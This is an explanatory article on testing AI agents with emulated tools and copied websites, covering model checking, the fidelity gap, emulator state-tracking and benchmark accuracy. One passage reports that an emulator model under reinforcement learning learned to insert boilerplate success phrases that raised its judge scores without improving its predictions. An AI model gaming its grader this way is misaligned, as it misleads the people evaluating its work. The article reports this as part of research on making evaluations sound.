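# Emulated Tools and Copied Websites as Test Environments for AI Agents

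## From scripted test worlds to emulated tools and copied websites

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling a software tool or clicking on a web page, and reading the results. Its live environment is the real software, data and people it deals with after release. Before release, developers usually test the agent in a substitute environment, or stand-in. Two kinds of stand-in are common for language-model agents. With an emulated tool, a second language model writes responses in place of the real tool. A website replica is a working copy or imitation of a website that the tester hosts and can reset. Tests in a stand-in don't affect the live environment, but because the two differ, a test score doesn't establish how well the agent will perform after release.

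### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. The clinic's booking system records every slot and who has taken it. That record is part of the state, which is everything the environment stores that can affect later responses. The agent sends a request to rebook, which is an action. The system frees the Tuesday slot and fills the Thursday one, and this change of state is the transition. The system then returns a text confirmation for Thursday at ten, which is the observation. The agent reads it and picks its next action, perhaps adding an entry to the patient's calendar, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops. An evaluator, which is a program or another model, then decides whether the run succeeded.

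In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of such environments, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t, the environment is in state s_t and the agent takes action a_t. A transition function P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) gives the probability of each possible next state, and an observation function O(o_t | s_t, a_t) gives the probability of each possible observation. "Partially observable" means that the agent never receives the state itself and has to work from its past actions and observations. If the booking system reports success but fails to save the change, the agent can't tell unless it looks again. The builder of a stand-in therefore has to get both the state changes and the observations right.

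Testing on the live booking system would avoid that labour, but the tester cannot undo a mistaken cancellation, and another caller may take the patient's slot within a minute. Li and colleagues also list high costs and data privacy among the reasons to avoid real systems, and add that nobody can reproduce the conditions of a real-world run. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that live search results and tool responses vary between runs, so a wrong answer by itself does not show that the model was at fault. For example, BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, has no fixed set of documents, so scores depend on the search service and the state of the web on the day. BrowseComp-Plus gives every model the same fixed collection, but the comparison then holds only for that collection. Zhu and colleagues compare such controlled tests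 to a wind tunnel, whose measurements apply to the conditions inside the tunnel.

### Proofs against a hand-written environment

Researchers who build robots and other autonomous systems faced the same difficulty before language-model agents existed, and some tried to prove that their systems followed the rules set for them. In model checking, a program searches every possible run of a system for one that breaks a stated rule. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) describes the classical setup, in which the designer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and the rule.

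In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) applied the method to belief-desire-intention agents, which are conventional programs. An agent's "beliefs" are stored entries about the world, its "desires" are long-term goals, and its "intentions" are the goals it is currently pursuing with plans a programmer wrote. The checker can read all of these directly.

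Their simplest case is a search-and-rescue robot on a three-by-three grid. The program picks an unchecked square, moves there and polls its sensors, repeating this until the sensors report a human or it has marked the whole area as empty. For the check, the researchers replaced the rubble, motors and sensors with a scripted environment, one whose possible responses a person has written in advance. This one has two possible responses, that a human is in the square or that no human is, and the checker follows both. Dennis and colleagues proved, among other things, that if the program never records seeing a human in this environment, it will eventually record a visit to all nine squares.

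That theorem concerns the program's own records and doesn't establish that the robot physically reaches a survivor. To prove that the robot will find the human, the researchers had to assume that its sensors report a human exactly when the robot shares the human's square, that the robot is where the program records it as being, and that the human stays put. If the human may move, the proof fails, because nothing ensures that the two ever occupy the same square at the same time. Dennis and colleagues count this explicitness as a merit of their method, since readers can object to assumptions stated in the theorem, while a conventional simulation would hide them in its code.

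The same researchers had already tested a satellite-control program in simulation and on test hardware, but the exhaustive search of model checking found further cases in which information changed faster than the program could handle. In one, news of a broken thruster arrived after the program had already aborted. The researchers added plans to cover these cases. The technique remains in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) favours the same checker because it examines the code that the agent will actually run.

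A cruise-control example from Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, shows how much the environment matters. The program receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. The most permissive environment allows every combination of inputs after every action, so a proof can carry over to real roads. Checking one rule about braking in this environment took 4,906 states and about 32 minutes. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe reduced this to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes. When the researchers removed the program's ability to override a driver who accelerates in an unsafe situation, the program broke the rule in the permissive environment but satisfied it in the restricted one.

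Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, consider a cruise control that crashes whenever someone presses both pedals. If the written environment leaves that case out, the verification succeeds, but the system crashes the first time a real driver presses both. They propose a monitor, a program that compares events during testing or after deployment with the assumptions behind the proof and raises a warning when events violate them. The warning means that the guarantee no longer holds, and the monitor does not provide a new one. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had earlier proposed that designers work out the weakest assumptions about the environment that would still secure the rule. Under either approach, the program is guaranteed to obey the rule only if the world behaves as assumed.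 *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) still lists ways of detecting that a model has stopped matching what it represents among the methods the field needs.

### Why hand-written environments do not scale

Four yes-or-no inputs give sixteen combinations at each step, and twenty give more than a million. Dennis and colleagues saw this growth in their satellite checks. With no possible failures, the check needed 33 states and 10 seconds; with three breakable thrusters, it needed 16,609 states and 1 hour 18 minutes. The comparison is rough because the rule was somewhat different in the two cases. For a more demanding rule, three breakable thrusters made the search too large to set up in reasonable time, so the researchers allowed only one thruster to break.

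Free text makes this harder, because a short list of possible responses cannot cover everything a shop's help page might contain. The satellite program receives the name of a flight plan from another component and passes it along without examining it, so the checkers could substitute a single placeholder for every such name. This does not work for a language model, since any word of a response can change what the model does next. A 30-day returns policy and a 14-day one call for different actions, and a stray error message may lead to another.

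In the permissive cruise-control environment, the program's actions don't affect which inputs arrive next. This is acceptable for testing a rule such as "accelerate only when it is safe", but the dentist's appointment task requires the agent to change the calendar correctly, which can't be tested if entries come and go at random. Developers therefore also have to write the transitions, such as what a cancellation does to the list of bookings, the patient's balance and the reminder due on Monday. Li and colleagues describe hand-built simulators as labour-intensive and limited in the situations they cover. No team can write out the rules and possible failures of every website and of the thousands of tools an agent may have. A language-model agent also has no readable list of beliefs for a checker to inspect, so testers mostly run it a limited number of times and score what happens.

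Emulated tools and website replicas each reduce how much of the test environment people have to script by hand. For an emulated tool, the emulator (a language model together with its prompt and any stored state) writes each response when the agent requests it. In a replica, running web software, either the site's own or an imitation, determines how the environment changes after each action. The table compares both with the older kinds of environment and the live system. The entries under "repeats exactly" describe only the environment; the agent may still act differently from one run to the next.

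| Environment | Who writes the responses | Stored state | Repeats exactly for the same actions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted responses | A person, in advance | Little or none | Yes; a model checker tries every listed alternative | Writing time, which grows with every tool and case |
| Coded simulator | A program built for the test | Yes, in the program's data | Yes, if the tester fixes any randomness | Programming work for each tool |
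| Emulated tool | A language model, during the run | Only if the tester supplies it | Not reliably | Little to set up, then a model call for each response |
| Website replica | Web software on the tester's machines | Yes, in the site's database | Largely, from the same starting state | Building, hosting and resetting the copy |
| Live system | The real software and people | Yes, and the tester can rarely rewind it | No | Little to build, but mistakes have real victims |

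The emulated tool differs from the other environments in the first column because nobody has written or run anything that fixes how it behaves. This gives it a wide reach but also makes it unreliable. Li and colleagues see the same tension across the field, between the reliability of environments made of code and the near-unlimited variety that a neural network can generate. Zhu and colleagues report that the same model weights with the same input can produce different outputs on different inference engines, the software that runs the model. Saving the emulator's prompt is therefore not enough to reproduce the environment.

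### The fidelity gap

None of the table's columns shows whether a stand-in gives the right answer about a given agent. For that one needs a number. The fidelity gap is the agent's result in the stand-in minus its result on the same measure in the live environment:

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, and ψ is the measure, which the tester applies once in the stand-in (s) and once in the real environment (r). The definition comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, where engineers have long trained controllers in simulation and found that they did worse on hardware. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes it from *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), which requires the measure to be the same in both environments.

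If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks in the stand-in and 65 of the same 100 live, G is 15 percentage points, and the stand-in overstated the agent's success rate. Where the measure is the rate of harmful actions, a positive G means that the stand-in overstated the danger, and a negative G is more alarming because it means the danger was understated. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) uses the absolute difference, which loses the sign, but it distinguishes the reality gap, which is how far two environments differ, from the performance gap, which is how far an agent's results differ between them. One gap can be large while the other is small. The review holds that an exact replica is neither practically achievable nor necessary for good transfer. A poor stand-in may also produce a G near zero by luck, if it leaves out time-outs that would have made the agent fail and also garbles some responses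 that the live tool would have returned correctly, so that the two errors cancel out. G applies to one agent, one measure and one pair of environments, so a small value for one agent does not guarantee a small value for another.

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four sources: observation, action, transition and reward.

An observation gap exists when an agent reads something different in a test from what it would read in live use. Test queries are mostly in tidy English, while real users make typing errors and write in many languages. A model that receives a request in Chinese may choose the correct tool but enter the city name in Chinese, causing the call to fail because the tool accepts only English values. For this kind of task, Liu and colleagues cite error rates that rise from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese for GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. These figures,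 which compare two languages on one benchmark, show that a change in input can greatly increase errors, but they don't measure the observation gap in any particular test environment.

The second source is differences in the available actions. A test might offer the agent six tools with distinct names and purposes, while a company's real system has accumulated several that overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a decoy that has the same name as the correct tool but empty or wrong parameter descriptions, to detect agents that choose by name alone.

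The transition gap is the difference between how simulated and real tools respond to a call. Simulated tools tend to succeed at once, whereas real ones time out, hit rate limits or return only half of a data record. For example, a payment request may time out after the bank has already taken the money. An agent that has only seen clean successes and failures may send the request again, and the customer pays twice. Liu and colleagues think this gap is often the most severe of the four, but their paper is a research agenda and offers no measurements to rank them.

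The reward gap concerns what counts as success. If a test checks only whether an agent found the right address, the agent passes even if it used a paid service when a free one would have done. On the live system, that lookup costs someone money. This source fits the formula less well than the other three, because G uses the same measure for the test and the live system. If that measure leaves out fees, G can be zero while the live agent wastes money on every task. To capture this loss, the tester has to include fees in ψ before making the comparison.

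## How a language model stands in for a tool

When an agent calls an emulated tool, the test program intercepts the call and passes it to the emulator, which writes the reply. ToolEmu, a system from 2023, tested agents this way, and *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the earlier work it builds on. Toolkits for building agents now include the technique. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has an experimental version, described in its *Environment simulation for evaluations*, and the Strands Agents toolkit includes ToolSimulator. Both can use an ordinary commercial language model as the emulator. Alibaba's Qwen Team instead trained a model for the job, which it describes in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026).

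### One call, from request to reply

Suppose an online shop wants to test a customer-service agent. A customer bought a $40 desk lamp and a $25 kettle in one order, sent the lamp back unopened, and wants store credit for it. The agent calls the shop's refund tool with two arguments, the order number A-17 and the item "desk lamp".

The test program must first intercept this call. ADK does so with a check that runs before every tool call, so the developer doesn't have to change the agent. For a tool the tester has listed, the check first looks for an injected response, which the tester has written in advance, and returns it if its conditions match the call. If no injected response applies, the check has a language model generate one. If the tester hasn't listed the tool, the real tool runs. A tester who lists the refund tool but forgets the tool that emails customers may therefore send a customer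 a real email. ADK also requires the listed name to match the tool's name exactly, so a typing error could leave the real refund tool in place.

If the emulator has to produce the response, the program assembles a prompt. In Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, the prompt contains the formats of the tool's arguments and response, the arguments the agent supplied, and the current state. The developer declares each tool as a function with a name, a description and typed arguments. Strands never runs the function's body, so it can be empty. For the refund, the emulator might have only the two arguments, the description "Refund one item of an order to the customer's store balance" and a note on the starting state. In that state, order A-17 contains a lamp and a kettle, both delivered, the customer's balance is $10, and the shop has six lamps in stock.

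The emulator uses this to write a response with a status of "approved", an amount of $40 and a refund number, RF-301. The program then checks the response against a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a response must contain and their types. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* describes checking both the agent's arguments before the emulator writes and the response before the agent reads it. If the schema requires a number for the amount, the check rejects "forty dollars", but it doesn't catch a wrong amount such as $65, the price of both items.

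Finally, Strands records the tool's name, the arguments, the response and the time in its stored state. The agent reads the response, tells the customer that the refund has gone through and chooses its next action. Any further call to an emulated tool goes through the same steps, and the prompt can now include the refund among the earlier calls. A language model can also emulate people. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses one emulator to write either the tool's response or the customer's next message, depending on what the agent has just done. Some auditing systems emulate entire scenarios.

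### What the refund has to change

A real shop's software would update its stored data as well as send a reply. If this shop puts unopened returns back on sale and logs every refund, one refund changes four existing values and creates one new record.

| Field | Before | After a correct refund | A mistake that the reply can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp's status within the order | Delivered | Refunded | The kettle also becomes "refunded" |
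| Status of the whole order | Delivered | Partly refunded | "Refunded", as if both items had come back |
| Customer's store balance | $10 | $50 | $75, the credit for both items |
| Lamps in stock | 6 | 7 | Still 6 |
| Refund log | No entry for this order | One entry with a number, item, amount and time | No entry, or a number other than RF-301 |

The reply "Refund of $40 for the desk lamp approved, number RF-301" fits every row of the last column. It contains no stock figure, balance or order status, so neither the agent nor a schema check can tell from it whether those values are right. A mistake in them will show only if a later call requests one of them, so it may go unnoticed if the agent's task ends with the refund.

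Liu, Hui and colleagues found very similar cases in practice. They collected tool calls from coded environments, ran the code to obtain the true reply and the true change of state, and asked seven general language models to predict both. One call, which records the return of a piece of equipment, changes four existing values and adds a log record, as the refund does. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote exactly the right reply but omitted one of the four values and the log record. GPT-5.4 also wrote the right reply and updated all four values correctly, but made up an identifier for the log record that didn't match the one the code generated. None of the seven models predicted the whole change correctly.

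Another call, which verifies a one-time passcode, changes five values in three places. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right reply, but again none produced the right state. All seven got the time of verification wrong. The code takes that time from the clock when it runs, so a model can't learn it by reading the code. Qwen3.5 came closest, with all five fields included and a time about 34 seconds off.

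Liu, Hui and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if it matches the true state exactly, so an approximate time and a missing log record both count as failures. In a test, a refund log entry whose time is off by half a minute would rarely affect what an agent does. But if the entry is missing, an agent that checks whether the customer has already had a refund will find nothing and may issue a second one. The emulator's error would then count as the agent's failure.

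### Where the state is kept

Whether such mistakes persist, vanish or contradict each other depends on how the stand-in keeps its state. In the simplest design it keeps none. The emulator receives the history h_t, meaning all earlier calls and responses, together with the new action a_t, and predicts the observation:

ô_t = f(h_t, a_t)

The hat marks a prediction. Qwen-AgentWorld works this way, and its prompt can also describe the starting state. On each call, the emulator has to reconstruct the current state from the conversation. After the refund, for example, the number of lamps in stock isn't written down anywhere. If the agent asks for it, the emulator has to work it out from the starting figure of six and the returned lamp. If the agent asks again ten calls later, the emulator has to work it out again and may get a different answer.

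*EnvSimBench* uses the opposite design. The prompt contains the full current state s_t and the tool's code c_t, and the emulator writes a list of changes, Δ̂_t, separately from its reply. An ordinary program then applies the changes:

(ô_t, Δ̂_t) = f(s_t, a_t, c_t)

ŝ_{t+1} = Apply(s_t, Δ̂_t)

For the refund, Δ̂_t should contain five operations, one for each row of the table. If the emulator leaves out the stock change, the record still shows six lamps and later calls receive that figure, but a tester can now find the mistake in the record. This method requires someone to write the state in a structured form and fit it into a prompt. In the data that Liu, Hui and colleagues used to train their own emulator, state and code together came to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) at most. A real shop's database is far larger, so the tester would have to choose which records to include.

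The two toolkits fall between these designs. Strands stores a description of the starting state, which it puts into every prompt, and a list of the calls made since. One tool's history includes another tool's calls only if the tester gives both tools a common label. Without the label, the history given to the balance tool's emulator omits the refund. Even with it, Strands by default keeps only the last 20 calls, so after 20 more calls the prompt contains the starting balance of $10 but not the $40 refund. If asked for the balance, the emulator will then most likely answer $10. A tester who expects long runs can raise the limit.

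Strands Agents sensibly advises testers to inspect the state before and after a run, but this design limits what they can see. They get only the starting description and the list of calls with their responses. That is enough to confirm that the agent refunded the right item at the right point in its sequence of calls, but it doesn't include a stock figure unless a call requested one.

ADK has a language model read the schemas of all the agent's tools and work out which tools depend on which, for example that one tool creates an order number and another looks it up. It then keeps a store of the identifiers and resources created during the session. If the agent looks up an order that doesn't exist, the emulator is supposed to return a "not found" error. This guards against the common mistake of inventing details for a nonexistent order. However, the documentation for the store lists identifiers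 and resources but not sums, so the customer's new balance still depends on the emulator's arithmetic. Order A-17 existed before the session began, so the tester should supply it as environment data to prevent a false "not found" error. This data can be a snapshot of part of the shop's database.

For tables of business data, Strands suggests the more private alternative of having the tester supply only summary statistics, such as averages and ranges. The emulator can then produce sales figures of a believable size without access to any actual records. This would be of little use for the refund, because an average order value does not show what this customer bought.

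### Showing the emulator code and past responses

A tool description such as "Refund one item of an order to the customer's store balance" does not specify whether the shop restocks the returned item, though the tool's code would. The toolkits still rely on descriptions and schemas, partly because testers often emulate tools whose code is unfinished or unavailable to them.

Supplying the code doesn't guarantee that the emulator will follow it. In the equipment-return case, four models independently gave the equipment the same status, a plausible word that appears nowhere in the code. In another case, a call submitted three wildlife sightings, and three models rejected all of them for invalid latitudes, although latitudes such as 38.75 are valid and the real tool accepted the sightings. In a third case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", even though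 the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. Liu, Hui and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to general knowledge overriding the facts in the prompt. An emulator could similarly refuse a refund because of a 30-day limit that many shops have but this shop does not.

Testers who have a tool's code may not need an emulator. Liu, Hui and colleagues got their correct answers by running the code, and a shop that can run its refund code against a test database gets the exact state changes without having to predict them. Showing the code to an emulator makes more sense when the code depends on outside services that the tester cannot copy.

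Real past responses show the emulator the layout, wording and typical values of the tool's output, which a schema conveys poorly. ADK accepts records of earlier runs for this purpose. Li, Inan and colleagues put one complete reference conversation into each prompt and tell the emulator to reuse a relevant result from it if there is one, and otherwise to generate something reasonable.

In their published example of a "reasonable" response, an agent working for an airline requested a customer's profile, which the reference conversation did not contain. The emulator drew on the customer's reservation and filled the remaining fields with plausible data, producing a profile with a New York address, a date of birth and a membership level of "regular". The profile looks correct, but if the airline's rules give different members different refunds, the correct action depends on a membership level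 that the emulator may have made up. An emulator that uses past responses as models can also copy their values along with their format. For example, it could follow the layout of last week's refund record when producing RF-301, but wrongly copy the customer's balance from it too.

### Training a model to be an emulator

The general models in these examples learned to write helpful text, and only incidentally to predict what software returns. The Qwen Team trained Qwen-AgentWorld specifically to make such predictions. It comes in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and emulates seven kinds of environment: tools reached through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android apps, websites and desktop computers. For the last three, the model reads and writes text descriptions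 of the screen instead of images.

The prompt for a language model that emulates a tool can have up to five parts. A task description specifies which environment to emulate, and an action space lists the operations available to the agent. An initial state describes what exists at the start, such as installed software or the contents of a database. Demonstrations give examples of actions with their results. A simulation instruction can impose special conditions, such as a nearly full disk.

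The team drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Some came from real terminals, tool servers, phones and browsers that the team ran itself, some from public logs, and some from its earlier work on agents. Training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the environment's next response in these recordings. It also trained on texts about law, medicine, finance and other fields, because the team reasoned that emulating a hospital's records system, for example, requires medical knowledge. Many recorded tool calls add little to training because the tool merely repeats its input, so the team excluded most of that text from the training signal but kept it as context.

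In the second stage, the model learned to reason in writing before it predicts. A general reasoning model produced three attempts at each of 10,250 examples, a separate judge model picked the best attempt at each, and the team kept the 7,094 that were good enough. The third stage used reinforcement learning on a pool of about 92,000 examples. In this method, the model generates predictions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples, a program also checked the answer and returned a pass or fail. The judge's scores counted nine times as much as the program's results.

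During training, the emulator began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores from the judge without making its predictions any better. In the refund example, such a reply could hide a wrong state. In response, the team relied on the pass-or-fail programs as an anchor, required exact matches wherever the correct content was fixed, and strictly separated the predicted response from the model's reasoning. It also tried rewarding predictions that a judge could not tell from real output, but the model barely improved with that reward.

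On the team's own benchmark, the larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of the best general model at 58.25. Using emulators to train agents gives a more practical comparison. An agent that scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval, a test of everyday digital tasks, reached 66.7 after training with a general Qwen model as the emulator and 69.7 with Qwen-AgentWorld. Specialised training evidently made the emulator more useful, though an emulator can be useful for practice and still give many wrong responses.

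A trained emulator can also be small. Liu, Hui and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples, and it correctly predicted complete states slightly more often than any of the seven general models. But a version trained only on calls that change the state learned to report success, so it never gave the right reply to a call that fails or changes nothing, and would, for example, approve a refund for an item the customer never bought.

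### Errors and delays on purpose

By default, emulators may be too helpful. Li, Inan and colleagues describe a calendar task in which the real software returned a short, fixed failure message, while the emulator returned an explanation that the new event clashed with a lunch break. With that hint, the agent corrected its plan and succeeded. Such hints are welcome in training, but in a test they give the agent help it would not get from the live tool.

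Testers can make the responses harder to handle in two ways. The first is to write the difficult response themselves. An injected response in ADK is either a fixed answer or an error with a code and a message, such as 503, "Service temporarily unavailable". The tester can attach conditions, so the error appears only for order A-17 or with a probability of 0.2. ADK can also delay an injected response by up to 120 seconds, which exposes agents that give up early or repeat a request. If a tool has several injections, ADK checks them in order and uses the first whose conditions hold.

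An injected error changes only what the agent reads. Suppose the tester wants the refund tool to fail like the timed-out bank payment described earlier, crediting the customer without confirming it. An injected 503 error reproduces the missing confirmation, but it doesn't give the emulated balance tool the customer's new balance of $50. A careful agent that checks the balance before retrying might see $10 and repeat the refund, which would be correct given that balance. To test for double payment, the tester also has to inject the new balance and any other value the agent might check.

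The second way is to give the emulator an instruction. In the Qwen Team's example, the emulator must simulate a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. The download of a large software package should reach 100%, but unpacking it should fail for lack of space, and a later check should show that the disk is full. One instruction covers the error and its consequences, which would otherwise have to be injected separately, but the tester depends on the emulator to follow it. The team used such instructions to train agents on intermittent errors, results spread over several pages and batch operations that partly fail.

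In one experiment, an agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test that spans 32 applications, fell from 32.4 to 31.5 after training with an uninstructed emulator but rose to 36.1 after training with an instructed one. Difficulty alone may not explain the gain, because the instructions also described response formats and the final state that counted as success, which gave the emulator more facts to work from. The researchers attribute the uninstructed version's failure to a lack of grounding, and they name the starting state as the bottleneck of the whole approach.

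Difficult responses also shift behaviour in ways that the live environment may not reward. The team told its emulated search engine to leave full answers out of the short snippets in its results. Agents trained on it went from opening 2.5 pages in full per task to opening 4, while agents trained on a live search engine, where the snippets often contained the answer, went from 2.5 to 1.5. A pass rate under imposed difficulty therefore measures how the agent copes with that difficulty and does not estimate the live pass rate. A failure probability of 0.2 is only as well justified as the tester's reason for choosing it.

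### What a seed repeats

Computers usually produce randomness from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed yields the same sequence of random draws. ADK lets the tester set a seed for each injected response. With a probability of 0.2 and a fixed seed, the test program returns the error at the same points in the sequence of calls each time the test runs. But if the agent makes an extra call first, the test program may return the error for a different request.

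The seed controls only that decision, not the text that the emulator writes when no injection applies. Li, Inan and colleagues ran their emulator at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of words, so the same refund request could produce a different refund number, or a refusal, on the next run. ADK's default emulator can also change over time, because the name "gemini-flash-latest" points to whichever version Google currently assigns to it. A test repeated after an update may run against a different model. The tester can avoid this by naming a fixed model version, or by hosting a model and freezing both its weights and the software that runs it.

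In these toolkits, "seeding" also means supplying the starting state. Even if every run begins with order A-17, a balance of $10 and six lamps, the emulator's responses can still differ from run to run.

To repeat a test exactly, the tester has to save the emulator's responses and return them as fixed injections whenever the agent makes the same calls. This works as long as the agent makes only calls that were recorded. If a new version of the agent checks the order before refunding the lamp, the recording contains no response to that extra call, so a person or the emulator has to write one.

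## How accurately language models reproduce tools and users

A tester can repeat a test exactly by saving the emulator's responses, but every repetition will include any mistakes in them. To measure how often emulators are right, researchers need calls whose correct results they know. *EnvSimBench* contains 400 such calls, which Liu, Hui and colleagues used to test seven language models.

### Four hundred calls with known answers

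The calls come from 167 small coded environments, such as a system for managing investment funds and one for logging in by phone. The researchers let GPT-4o-mini act as an agent in each environment for up to 30 steps, ran every call in Python and recorded the stored state before and after it. From these records they chose 400 calls of varying difficulty. In 100 of them, the state should not change, either because the call fails (20) or because it succeeds without altering anything, as a lookup does (80). The other 300 make between one and twelve changes.

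The benchmark scores the reply and the resulting state separately, and counts each as correct only if it exactly matches the real one. A model that gets four of five changes right therefore scores zero for the state.

The models left the state correct in 99 or 100% of calls that should not change it, but produced the correct state in only 10 to 23% of calls that should. The table gives the percentages for the 300 state-changing calls. The first two columns of figures come from the main experiment, in which the models answered without reasoning first, and the third comes from a supplementary run with reasoning.

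| Model | Exact reply | Exact state | Exact state, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| GLM-5 | 81.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7 | 10.0 | 19.0 |

The near-perfect result on the other 100 calls is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that always answered "no changes" would score 100% on them. Many models left the list empty even for calls that should have changed several values. For a lookup, the reply matters more than the state because it is all the agent receives. On the 80 successful calls that change nothing, the models' replies matched exactly in 65 to 84% of cases.

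The models' overall scores of 32.5 to 42.3% for correct states apply only to the mix of calls the researchers chose, in which three calls change the state for every one that doesn't. The rate would be higher for an agent that mostly reads records and lower for one that mostly edits them.

Accuracy also falls as a call makes more changes to the state. The models got the state right in 36 to 72% of calls that made one change, 8 to 28% of those that made two, and 0 to 4% of those that made five, like the desk-lamp refund described earlier.

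Liu, Hui and colleagues call this drop the "state-change cliff", although accuracy does not fall steadily as the number of changes rises. At seven changes, several models recovered to between 31 and 50%. The researchers found that nearly all the large calls that models got right repeat one simple pattern. For example, one call blocks ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar, and a model that recognises the pattern only has to count through the dates. The refund has half as many changes but is harder, because the balance, the stock figure and the order status each follow a different rule.

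### Right reply, wrong state

GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply to 81.7% of the state-changing calls but produced the right state for only 21.3%. Even if every correct state came with a correct reply, the remaining 60.4% of calls must have combined a correct reply with a wrong state. In general,

P(reply right and state wrong) ≥ P(reply right) − P(state right)

The same subtraction gives at least 58.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 53.0% for GPT-5.4, 50.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.3% for Qwen3.5. Hidden errors of this kind affected at least two in five state-changing calls with these five models.

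Liu, Hui and colleagues also report that in calls with at least three changes, 50 to 64% of the wrong states produced by GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came with a perfect reply, though their detailed tables imply at least 75% for GLM-5. In calls with one change, all of Gemini's wrong states came with a perfect reply.

For testing, an emulator's most serious errors are those where it replies correctly but stores the wrong data, because the agent has no reason to check again and the log looks like a success. Errors in the reply itself can be noticed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 emulated a call to analyse one Japanese stock, Toyota, it reported analysing two and invented results for Sony. A tester who reads the log can spot that, and a careful agent might question it. A call to submit three wildlife sightings produced both kinds of error. DeepSeek rejected the sightings as duplicates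 made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 correctly reported that three sightings had been added, but stored them under the wrong observers and times.

A hidden error can also make a bad agent look good. Suppose the agent handling the lamp refund mistakenly refunds the kettle too. The emulator replies "approved" both times but fails to add the second credit to the customer's balance. An evaluator that checks the balance finds $50, the correct amount for the lamp alone, and passes an agent that would have cost a real shop $25.

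Stronger models do not necessarily make fewer such errors. Liu, Hui and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 without special training. Between the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions, the share of exact replies over all 400 calls rose from 2.3% to 62.8%, while the share of correct states fell from 35.0% to 29.5%. The larger model's replies looked far more like the real tool's, so a wrong state was harder to notice.

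Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had low reply scores mostly because of a harmless error. They tended to return the bare message, such as "Security not found", without the structured wrapper that the real tool puts around it. The researchers suggest that such models may be safer emulators, because a monitoring program can detect the mismatch. This is doubtful, since the wrapper can be missing whether the state is right or wrong, so its absence doesn't show which states are wrong. The mismatch also became less common when Claude's reasoning was switched on. Its exact replies rose from 12.0 to 60.7%, but its correct states rose only to 19.7%, so at least 41% of its state-changing calls had a perfect reply and a wrong state.

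### Is the scoring too strict?

Some failures are unavoidable under exact matching, because the correct state contains clock times or record numbers that no model can predict. Liu, Hui and colleagues examined six of the models and found that 23 to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved such values.

A marker that allowed for unpredictable values might double some scores or more, but the models would still get most calls with three or more changes wrong. GPT-5.4 got 48 of these 250 calls right, and about 57 of the 202 it got wrong involved an unpredictable value. Counting all 57 as correct would raise its score from 19% to 42%, and the same allowance would raise DeepSeek's from 8% to 30%. These are upper limits, because some of those calls contained other mistakes. In the passcode call, for example, GPT-5.4 predicted no changes at all.

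Many of the remaining errors are omissions. Among failed calls that involved three or more changes and should have added something new to the state, such as a log record, the models left out the addition in 68 to 79% of cases. An emulator could therefore update a customer's balance correctly but omit the only record of how it changed.

Some groups also contain only four to six calls with a given number of changes, so a single call can move a score by 17 to 25 percentage points. The researchers therefore built a second set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changes from zero to twelve. Accuracy again fell as the number of changes rose. The models got 53 to 81% of the states right with one change, 22 to 39% with two, and 1 to 6% with five. For Gemini, the 95% interval was 72 to 88% with one change and about 2 to 10% with five, so chance in the choice of calls can't explain the difference.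 The second set doesn't separate the effect of the number of changes from that of other sources of difficulty, such as complicated tool rules.

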